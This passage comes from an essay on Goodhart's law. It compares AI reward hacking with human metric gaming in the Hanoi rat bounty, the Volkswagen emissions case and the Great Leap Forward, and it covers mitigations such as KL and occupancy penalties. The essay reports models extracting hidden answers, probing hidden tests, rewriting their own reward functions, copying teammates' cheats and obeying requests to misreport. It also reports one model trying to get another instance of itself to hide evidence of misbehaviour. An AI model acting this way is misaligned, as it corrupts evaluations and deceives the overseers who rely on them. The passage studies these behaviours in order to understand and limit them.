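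Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they act on. The simplest add surface features that scorers overrate, such as length or flattery. A model may also learn to fabricate reasoning to support its answers. Other exploits take advantage of a particular judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and logs that people use to check the work. Drawing on many separate studies, they hypothesize that models progress from surface features to tampering as their capability and the optimization pressure grow.

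A model can pad its answers without representing the scorer, but it is unlikely to rewrite a test without some representation that the test decides the outcome. So an agent that works out how someone will grade its work and then manipulates the grader comes closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of an adversary. It takes into account that someone is using the proxy, even if its only goal is a high score.

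A model may also exploit flaws in the measure after training has ended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploits that a model learns during training from those it uses in deployment, when it is working on somebody's task. Training may often produce the deployed behaviour, but the behaviour can occur without any reward on offer.

People who game a metric for money or a job are a closer parallel to a trained model than people captured by the metric. Someone gaming a metric looks for the easiest way to raise it, while captured people still care about what the number measures and have little use for a false one. A trained model lacks the ulterior motive of someone gaming a metric, but its training gives it no more reason than that person has to care whether a high score is deserved. Anyone who predicted AI behavior from captured people would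 therefore expect too few exploits, even if they correctly accounted for the difference in optimization strength.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

Exploits can be so common that evaluators can no longer tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models for their developers and the public, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

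The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, when it may not have tried to for long. Counting them as successes credits it with skill it did not show. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, though it had other reasons to think the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models.

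METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It warned that prompts and exact task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This was more adversarial than the exploits, because concealment is directed at the people who set the test, and an agent can exploit a test without any concern for them. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt behaviour. It added that if future models visibly misbehaved far less, that could be *more* worrying, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected exploits could therefore mean either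 that models exploit less or that they hide it better.

### How often models exploit their tests

Published exploit rates range from zero to almost 90% of runs, largely because researchers give models very different opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require software tools. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could break an explicit rule to pass the test, submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault.

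| Situation | Model | Exploit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software tasks | Frontier models in 2025 | 0.7% | METR, cited in *Every Model Cheats* |
| Research engineering tasks | Frontier models in 2025 | over 30% | METR, cited in *Every Model Cheats* |
| Chess against a stronger opponent | OpenAI's o3 | 88% | Palisade Research, cited in *Every Model Cheats* |
| Tasks with software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
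| Tasks with software tools | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| Machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut | Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | *BAITBENCH* |
| Machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | *BAITBENCH* |
| Programming with a faulty test, working alone | GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | Vaid |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling rates for mechanisms as different as exploiting a learned reward and tampering with a test environment. Rates also vary with the task, the software around the model and the definition of an exploit.

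Task clarity greatly affects how often coding agents game their tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their code. The rates were 0 to 2.1 percent on clear problems and 22.2 to 44.4 percent on ambiguous ones, where an agent could not be sure what a correct program should do.

Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the known solutions from the environment. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. These attempts usually began after an honest effort had stalled, and they were most common on the hardest tasks. An easy set of tasks could therefore make a model look much more honest than it is. Gui deliberately chose challenging tasks, so the results don't show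 how often models would do this in ordinary work.

Gui interprets the attempts as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer, not as a sign of intelligence. If so, some behaviour that looks like a deliberate attack on the scorer may be closer to a habit. But Gui did not test this by training models with and without such leaks. Some of the models also identified the task as a benchmark while they searched, so their behaviour may have come from both a habit and an internal representation of the scorer.

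It isn't clear whether more capable models exploit tests more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found that stronger models generally cheated more. *EvilGenie* found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, but couldn't rule out that they were cheating on harder tasks instead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a cheating rate of zero in one benchmark, Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in another, and Gui found almost no attempts by Opus 4.8. Because the tests differed, these figures don't show that the behaviour rose and then fell.

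Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, comes closer to isolating the effect of optimization. *EvalSafetyGap* reports exploit rates in the tool-use benchmark of 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. This fits the claim that stronger optimization brings more exploitation, but it covers only one family of models, and the survey treats it as no more than suggestive.

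Most of these tests put a flaw within the model's reach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that models clearly can behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would under natural conditions. The review covers a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, a sequence that may never arise by accident. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, though they had not been trained to. This happened less than 1 percent of the time, but neither retraining on the easier tasks nor training the models to be harmless eliminated it.

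### What agents know about their scorer

In Vaid's experiments, how often agents cheated depended heavily on what they were told about the scoring. GPT-5.6-luna rarely cheated alone, but in teams that had not yet shared any work, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid found that the gap was explained by one sentence, included only in the team instructions, which said that agents' code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. With that sentence added, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and with it removed, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did.

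The sentence told the agents only that the tests would decide the outcome, not how to cheat. That kind of knowledge turns an ordinary optimizer into an adversary under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Vaid prefers another explanation, that the agents took acceptance as permission. When agents copied an accepted cheat, their written reasoning often mentioned the acceptance, though Vaid cautions that such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. Whichever explanation is right, one sentence about the scoring raised the number of cheats more than sevenfold, with no change to the model or the rule against cheating.

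When agents share their work, one agent can also find a flaw that the others then exploit without having to search for it. When the team's record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Counting the options each agent tried would miss most of this effect, because the agents were building on another agent's discovery.

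Vaid cites research showing that people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But seeing an accepted cheat did not affect every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, and notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

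Appealing to a model's standards may have little effect. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that drew attention to the validity of the results lowered the exploit rate by about 6 percentage points, from above 50 percent. Specific warnings worked better in Vaid's teams of agents. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others cheated too. One warning from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule, reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

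### People and machines with the same instructions

None of these studies gives people the same task. The closest direct comparison between people and machines concerns dishonest instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), most of them using the die-roll task. In their version, participants saw the die on a screen and reported ten rolls, each paying between 1 and 6 cents.

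The first two studies examined how people instruct a machine. When participants reported their own rolls, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to write an explicit rule for what a machine should report for each number, about 75 percent asked for honesty. The share fell to about half when they chose among example datasets for training the machine, and to about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

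The machines in these two studies were simple programs that carried out people's choices, so the results are about human behavior. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because nobody has to spell out a lie. Someone who turns it toward profit chooses how much weight a proxy gets and leaves the method to the machine. A person's reluctance to falsify a number may therefore do little to prevent false reports once they can set a goal instead of doing the reporting.

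In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from chatbots than from human agents. Another 975 participants and GPT-4 then acted as agents. The human agents could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the instruction writer had wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

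People and machines both overwhelmingly complied when the instructions asked for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, by reporting a six every time, GPT-4 nearly always obeyed, but many human agents reported honestly instead. The result held when Köbis and colleagues gave each group the instructions meant for the other, so the gap did not come from the wording.

A further study used a tax-reporting task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 percent of which would go to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring nothing. Across both tasks, human agents complied with about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating. AI models complied with about 60 percent in the tax task and about 95 percent in the die-roll task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which are now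 old.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three short messages as safeguards. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another pointed out that misreporting the die was dishonest, and the last explicitly forbade it. They placed each message either in the standing instructions that a developer would write or at the end of the user's request.

The explicit ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped complying with requests to cheat whichever message it received, but the three other models still usually cheated unless they received that ban in that position. Cheating was easier to prevent in the tax task, where most of the models, except Llama, were predominantly honest after any message at the end of the request. But a user who wants a model to cheat is unlikely to end the request by forbidding it. A general message in the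 standing instructions would be much more practical, but it was less effective.

In the delegation experiments, the instructions asked the model to misreport, so it did not have to discover a flaw. These experiments therefore measure obedience to a person's request, not unprompted pursuit of a proxy. Vaid's agents cheated against their instructions. A perfectly obedient model would cheat every time in the delegation experiments and never in Vaid's, so a high cheating rate in one set of experiments is weak evidence about the rate in the other.

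The comparison does show that delegating to a machine can remove a restraint. A human agent may refuse to make a false report, even when they would be paid to comply, and the models of that period refused much less often. In a supplementary study, people who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Customers' choices could therefore make dishonest systems more common, even if no developer set out to train one.

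Tests that use loopholes come closer to unprompted gaming, because the agent has to notice the flaw in its instructions itself. For example, a user might ask for "some" of a set of items, clearly meaning several, and the agent might hand over one. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models ambiguous requests like this, along with standing instructions that conflicted with what the user wanted. The models tended to misread the requests in whichever way suited the standing instructions.

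Confusion would not explain that pattern, because a confused model should misread a request just as often when it had nothing to gain. An agent that exploits loopholes interprets the same words differently depending on its aims, so it must have identified both meanings. These requests are well suited to comparing people with models, since both can read them. But a standing instruction is enough to give a model a competing aim, while a person needs a reason to adopt one, such as payment. A difference in how often they misread requests could reflect how strongly each held the competing aim, as well as how readily each exploits loopholes.

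## Human institutions that pushed a metric hard

Critics of the argument object that it compares AI with the wrong human case, because a training run may resemble an organization more than a person with a Fitbit. John and Shelley pursued steps on their own for one holiday, and on most evenings they still cared about other things, such as dinner. An organization can have thousands of people pursue a metric for decades and replace anyone who scores too low.

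An organization that selects by a metric year after year can lose all its honest members, even if nobody becomes more willing to cheat. Suppose a firm has 100 sales staff, 10 of whom are willing to fake sales. Each year it dismisses the lower-scoring half, and everyone who stays trains one recruit to work the same way. If the fakers always score highest, their number rises from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then, after four years, 100.

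### A bounty on rats

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats because they feared bubonic plague. The historian Michael Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the city's Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt rats in the sewers and went on strike. The city put a bounty on rats and eventually paid any resident one cent for each tail.

The daily count of dead rats soon rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days. On 21 June it reached 20,112, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. After about three months, officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over the surrounding region of Tonkin.

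Nobody knows how far the count diverged from the goal, because nobody could count the living rats. John and colleagues report that when the city ended the bounty, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Culture Trip's *The Story Behind Hanoi's Rat Massacre of 1902* mentions a plague outbreak in 1906 that killed at least 263 people, but plague was already spreading through the region, so the bounty may not have contributed.

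The Hanoi case supports the objection in one respect. No single resident needed to search very hard, because people across the city were looking for easy ways to produce tails to claim the bounty. The strike might have restrained the campaign, but it was followed by an offer to people with fewer scruples or greater need.

### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen's case is closer to the behaviour that worries AI evaluators, because its cars behaved differently under test. American regulators wanted cleaner air and measured each model's exhaust in a laboratory. In 2006, Volkswagen's managers realized they could not build a diesel engine that met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognized the laboratory test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the emission controls fully on during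 a test and reduced them on the road.

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Some of the cars passed the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, and admitted the truth in September 2015, when the regulators were threatening to withhold approval from its next diesel models.

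This was adversarial Goodhart, and it took very little search because the engineers knew how the regulators would measure the cars and could write software for that measurement directly. It is the same kind of failure as a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, so it counts against the view that human institutions produce only milder versions of AI failures.

However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to the harm. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution Volkswagen's American cars had already emitted would cause about 59 early deaths. In China, the reported figure was less than twice the true one, but the exaggeration contributed to a famine that killed millions.

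### Harvests on paper

During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao Zedong's government tried to industrialize China rapidly. It needed grain to feed the cities and pay for imports, and it relied on local officials to report the size of the harvest. Superiors praised officials who reported record harvests and denounced those who expressed doubt. An official who reported honestly could look like a failure or an enemy beside a neighbouring official who exaggerated.

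The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. Later official statistics put it at about 200 million. Such an overstatement was especially harmful because the state used reported harvests to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a village grew 100 tonnes but reported 190, and the state took 30 percent of the reported harvest. The state would take 57 tonnes and leave the village 43, whereas an honest report would have left it 70.

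The state took about a quarter of the national harvest in 1957 and about two-fifths in 1959, though it later sold some of that grain back to villages. Harvests also fell in 1959 and 1960. Most estimates of excess deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. False reports were only one cause of the deaths. Officials also moved farm workers to steelmaking and construction, forced farmers to adopt harmful methods and organized communal kitchens that wasted food.

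The pressure continued after senior leaders learned that the figures were false. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign, and Mao dismissed him and began purging people with similar views. The leadership cut procurement, imported grain and gave farmers back some control over their work only in the early 1960s, after mass starvation.

The Great Leap Forward shows that human metric-chasing is not always mild. In terms of optimization strength, the officials searched few options, because they could raise the number just by writing down a larger one. The harm was so large because the government acted on that number and had enormous power to change the world.

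### Poor methods without cheating

A metric can also do damage when everyone is honest. In science, the goal is reliable knowledge, and a common proxy is the number of papers a researcher has published. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that competition for jobs can spread poor methods even if no scientist tries to game the count. This requires only that methods vary, that some lead to more publications, and that students and colleagues copy the methods of successful laboratories.

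They built a simulation of 100 laboratories to test this reasoning. Each laboratory has a *power* W, the chance that it detects a true hypothesis, and an *effort* e, between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorous its work is. The chance that it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Rigorous studies take longer, so the chance that a laboratory begins a new study at each step is 1 − 0.2·log10(e). One in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones.

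The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The table compares such a laboratory with less rigorous ones over 100 steps, using the two formulas and leaving out attempts to replicate earlier work.

| Effort | Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
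| 10 | 27% | 6.4 | 19.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In this model, the least rigorous laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most rigorous. It even publishes more true findings, because rigour slows research without improving power. But the literature is much worse for readers, who want to know which findings are true.

In the simulation, laboratories sometimes close, and new ones that resemble the most productive survivors take their place. As the cycle repeats, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories check one another's work, and set the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the reward for a new publication. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

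The real-world evidence is weaker than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the decades despite repeated, well-known appeals for larger studies. Meanwhile, newly hired evolutionary biologists at the French research agency CNRS averaged 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005.

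We would expect these figures if hiring rewarded quantity over rigour. But statistical power stayed flat, while the simulation suggests research should have got worse. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Methods may have already reached a poor but stable level before the reviews began, or scientists' own standards may have offset the pressure to publish.

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) models how such a balance could arise. The competitors in the model also copy winners and replace losers, but they have some intrinsic wish to do their jobs well. In the simulations, corruption rises to a fairly stable level that depends on the strength of that wish and on how much the proxy reveals about the goal. More intense competition affects how the system reaches that level. If the model is right, a selection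 process can weaken people's restraint without removing it.

Braganza represents the quality of a proxy by the angle between the proxy and the goal. At 60 degrees, work aimed only at the proxy produces half as much of the goal as work aimed directly at it, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. At 90 degrees it produces none, and at 120 degrees it does harm. Competition over a metric could therefore be equally fierce in two institutions but help the goal in one and harm it in the other.

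Laboratories still compete for publications. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* proposes ways to slow the selection of bad science, including awarding some funding by lottery. A lottery weakens the link between a laboratory's output and its survival, which reduces the selection pressure without requiring a better measure of good science.

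### Who selects the people in charge

These four institutions took very different lengths of time to correct themselves. The Hanoi bounty lasted months, the famine lasted years, and the competition for publications has lasted decades. John and colleagues explain this by arguing that a proxy can't drift far from its goal if the regulator that applies it is also under selection pressure. Where regulators face few such constraints, as in some human institutions, the failure can be persistent and far-reaching.

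John and colleagues' main example is a company that pays sales staff by the number of calls they make. The staff hang up early to fit in more calls. Sales fall, so managers have a reason to change the measure. If they don't, the company may go bankrupt, and its bad measure disappears with it. John and colleagues suggest that this pressure passes down through every level of a company, because each manager's results depend on stopping the level below from gaming its measure.

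Economists have shown that the less faithfully a measure reflects what an employer wants, the less pay the employer should attach to it, which helps explain why so many companies pay fixed wages. Many companies seem to have learned not to push their metrics hard, so the argument that individuals pursue metrics weakly may apply to many institutions too.

The Great Leap Forward fits this account well. Mao's government could not be voted out or driven out of business by a competitor, and it punished the officials who might have corrected it. For this reason, John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be worse in economies without markets. Their example is a Soviet factory that met its weight target by making one gigantic nail, a story they call apocryphal.

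Volkswagen fits it less well. The company competed in a market throughout, and competition gave it a reason to cheat. Buyers wanted powerful, economical cars, and other people breathed most of the fumes. Market selection kept Volkswagen close to its own goal, profit, but did not advance the regulators' goal of clean air. John and colleagues note the general problem that profit is itself a proxy for social welfare and can diverge from it through pollution. The correction at Volkswagen came from a measurement the company did not control.

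Selection can even keep a bad measure in place. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up. Princeton controlled its own grading but was competing for students who liked high grades. A university that ignored publication counts when hiring might face similar trouble if funders and rankings continued to use them. Selection on the regulator therefore limits divergence only if the regulator's survival depends on something closer to the goal than the proxy is.

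### Too much efficiency

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argues that, in both human institutions and machine learning, effectively optimizing a proxy eventually leaves the goal much worse off than not optimizing at all. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law. His model for it is *overfitting*, in which a system learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. He thinks something similar happens when schools get better at raising test scores or political parties get better at winning votes.

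If he is right, the objection from institutions changes the argument about AI but doesn't defeat it. Human institutions would be examples of what strong optimization does, and people could use the worst of them as a warning about AI. The comparison with John and Shelley would still be misleading, but only because they are the wrong humans to study.

Sohl-Dickstein's law is too general as stated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that some kinds of proxy error make excessive optimization useless but not harmful. With such errors, a school that pursued test scores more efficiently would waste effort without making its pupils' education worse. Sohl-Dickstein describes his own social examples as possibly facile.

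He also acknowledges a complication from machine learning. When he fitted models of three sizes to the same 10 data points, increasing the model's capacity first made the results worse and then made them better. The model with 4 adjustable numbers could not match the points exactly but gave a reasonable curve. The one with 10 could match them only by swinging wildly between them. The one with 10,000 matched them with a smooth curve.

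He warns that applying this remedy to society would be a terrible idea, because it would make institutions blindly better at pursuing the wrong thing. The comparison between models and institutions may not hold here. A very large model can fit its examples in many ways, and training often settles on a smooth one, but a government that becomes more powerful has no comparable tendency to pursue its targets harmlessly.

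### Where institutions and training runs still differ

If an institution's 1,000 employees each try one new idea a week, they will have tried 60,000 ideas after 60 weeks, as many options as in the largest samples in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. The number of options alone therefore distinguishes AI systems less clearly from large organizations than from a walker choosing a route home.

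But Gao and colleagues' model produced those 60,000 answers to a single question, and the institution would need 1,000 people working for more than a year to match that number. Each human attempt also takes much more time and work. A laboratory may spend months trying a new method, and a car maker has to design, build and certify an engine. This discourages people from trying ideas that seem unlikely to work, including some that would raise the proxy enormously while defeating the goal.

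Feedback in institutions is also slower than in reinforcement learning. A young scientist may wait years to learn whether her methods will get her a job, and by then luck, fashion and her supervisor's reputation have all affected the result. If a scientific generation lasts ten years, sixty years of competition amount to six rounds of selection. A reinforcement learning run can make thousands of adjustments, each based on a score that arrives soon after the answer. But some human feedback is quick. Rat catchers in Hanoi were paid a cent as soon as they handed in a tail, and the bounty went wrong within three months.

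People usually game a metric slowly, which gives others time to notice. Volkswagen's deception lasted for years, but outsiders discovered it while the company was still selling the cars. Successful tricks also spread slowly, because somebody has to teach them to each new employee. By contrast, a change to a trained model affects every copy its developer then deploys, including those working where nobody checks the results.

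Institutions also depend on people who may refuse to cooperate. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, some engineers objected to the software as early as 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and not get caught. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California's regulators that the cars behaved differently on the road. The company formally admitted the deception about two weeks later.

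That employee could end the deception because there was an independent regulator to tell. Peng Dehuai's criticism was followed by a purge that made other officials more afraid to report honestly. In Hanoi, the sewer workers' refusal did not prevent the bounty. Dissent inside an institution is therefore an unreliable restraint, and selection can weaken it further by removing the people most likely to object.

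AI systems may also have this restraint. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every case where it saw that another agent's cheat had been accepted, as a conscientious employee might. But a large organization contains people with different upbringings, loyalties and reasons to object. A thousand copies of one model are much more likely to share a blind spot, so if one copy misses a problem, the other 999 may add little protection.

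Together, these differences make it plausible that AI training can exploit a proxy faster and more thoroughly than an institution can, but they don't imply that the resulting harm will always be greater. For example, a government that controls a country's grain can do far more damage with a crude lie than a summarizer can with even the most optimized summary.

### Which cases people remember

Famous cases are not a fair sample of how institutions use metrics. Vann found the Hanoi records by chance in a French archive in 1995, when he opened a file called "Destruction of Animals in the City" because he liked its morbid title. He published an article in 2003 and assumed a few dozen colleagues had read it. Economists and business journalists began to cite it only after the producers of *Freakonomics*, a popular economics programme, invited him to discuss it in 2012.

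Records of a bounty that roughly worked probably survive in the archive, but writers may be less likely to retell a dull story. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 incentive schemes end in disaster and the other 950 go slightly wrong. If writers retell half of the disasters but only one in a thousand of the others, readers will hear about 25 disasters and about one ordinary scheme. They will think that 96 percent of schemes end in disaster, when the true figure is 5 percent.

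Some cases of metric gaming become famous because they are funny, even if they did little harm. John and colleagues retell a story about typists at a company that paid per keystroke, who apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Someone who learned about metrics from such stories would overestimate how often people game metrics and might underestimate how much harm this can do.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. The Volkswagen case is famous because the company was caught, and a company that hid similar software more carefully might still be selling its cars. Gradual damage can also escape notice. No single paper marks the moment when competition for publications went too far, and few people would tell the story without a striking detail such as a severed tail or an engine that detects tests.

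Despite this bias, one well-documented famine, however unusual, is enough to show that human institutions can pursue a number with catastrophic results. But the bias means we can't estimate how badly a typical institution does by averaging Hanoi, Volkswagen and the Great Leap Forward, or use that average to judge whether AI is worse.

A better estimate has to include the cases where nothing memorable happened. Jacob and Levitt's study of Chicago schools included them by examining classrooms across the district instead of collecting scandals. They estimated that only a small minority of classrooms had serious cheating, even though jobs could depend on test scores.

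## What limits proxy optimization in AI systems

The institutional cases suggest that people sometimes optimize a proxy much harder than the argument assumes. Other critics dispute the second premise, that AI training and search optimize a proxy strongly. Developers deliberately limit optimization, and a trained system may not pursue its score at all, even though it was trained on that score.

A restraint can apply to training, which changes the model, or to search at run time, such as best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. Many restraints apply to only one of these.

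### A penalty for moving away from the original model

Developers commonly restrain language models by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, training maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the divergence, where developers choose β. If training works perfectly, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

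Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 90 percent of the time, whose proxy score and true value are both 0. It gives a good answer 9.9 percent of the time, whose score and value are both 1. The remaining 0.1 percent of the time, it gives a terrible answer with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −5.

| Penalty (β) | Chance of the good answer | Chance of the terrible answer | Average true value | KL divergence in nats |
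|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 3% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.33 | 60% | 12% | −0.01 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 59% | −2.54 | 4.18 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the average value is nearly three times the original model's, but with a penalty of 0.2, the terrible answer becomes the most likely one. The average proxy score rises in every row, so developers can't use that score to find the right β. The method also assumes that the original model seldom does anything terrible. Kwa and colleagues proved that even then, some heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty fail. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected true quality much as early stopping did.

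The KL penalty also does not limit searches made after training. Someone who samples 100 answers from the model trained with β = 0.5 and keeps the highest-scoring one will get the terrible answer about 96 percent of the time. The penalty therefore weakens the second premise for training, by an amount that depends on β, but not for search at run time.

### Limiting the states an agent reaches

When an agent takes many steps, small changes in its behaviour can have large effects. A driving agent might copy a careful driver at 99 steps out of 100 but take a different road at the first junction. It would then spend the rest of the journey in places the driver never went.

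In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalize changes in an agent's *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions it meets over time. They start from how designers choose proxies. In one test case, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes in this setting because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

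They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Reward hacking* then means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This definition is much more permissive than Skalse and colleagues' because the proxy can be very wrong about states that the base policy never reaches.

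Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which squares the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averages the squares over the base policy, and subtracts one. Because the ratios are squared, making a rare event common produces a very large divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to 1 percent gives a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

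A short calculation explains why this helps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimization can raise the proxy by raising the error, but by a standard inequality the average error can rise by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. So

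r × true gain ≥ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ².

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If r is 0.4, the lower bound is slightly negative, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward. A proxy with a lower r therefore needs a stronger penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. In all four, penalizing changes in occupancy gave better true reward than penalizing changes in actions. In some, the researchers had trouble finding an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and allowed a worthwhile improvement.

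In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further by training the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. An imaginary adversary chooses that reward in response to the agent's behavior. This gives a tighter guarantee. In the example with r = 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least about 0.46.

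In five environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and roughly competitive true rewards. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because their agents were trained for worst-case return. They also restricted the adversary to weighted combinations of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This version lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features absent from training.

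Both methods require a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier method sets r to whichever value gave the best true reward, which a developer usually can't check. They instead tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The r they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

The guarantees also don't cover an agent that enters states the base policy never visits. The penalty for entering them is infinite in principle, but in practice it depends on a neural network's estimate of how much more often the agent reaches each state than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the original method still entered such states because the network was undertrained. Training it more significantly reduced the visits. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and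 glucose tests, but warn that the network may have missed rare ones.

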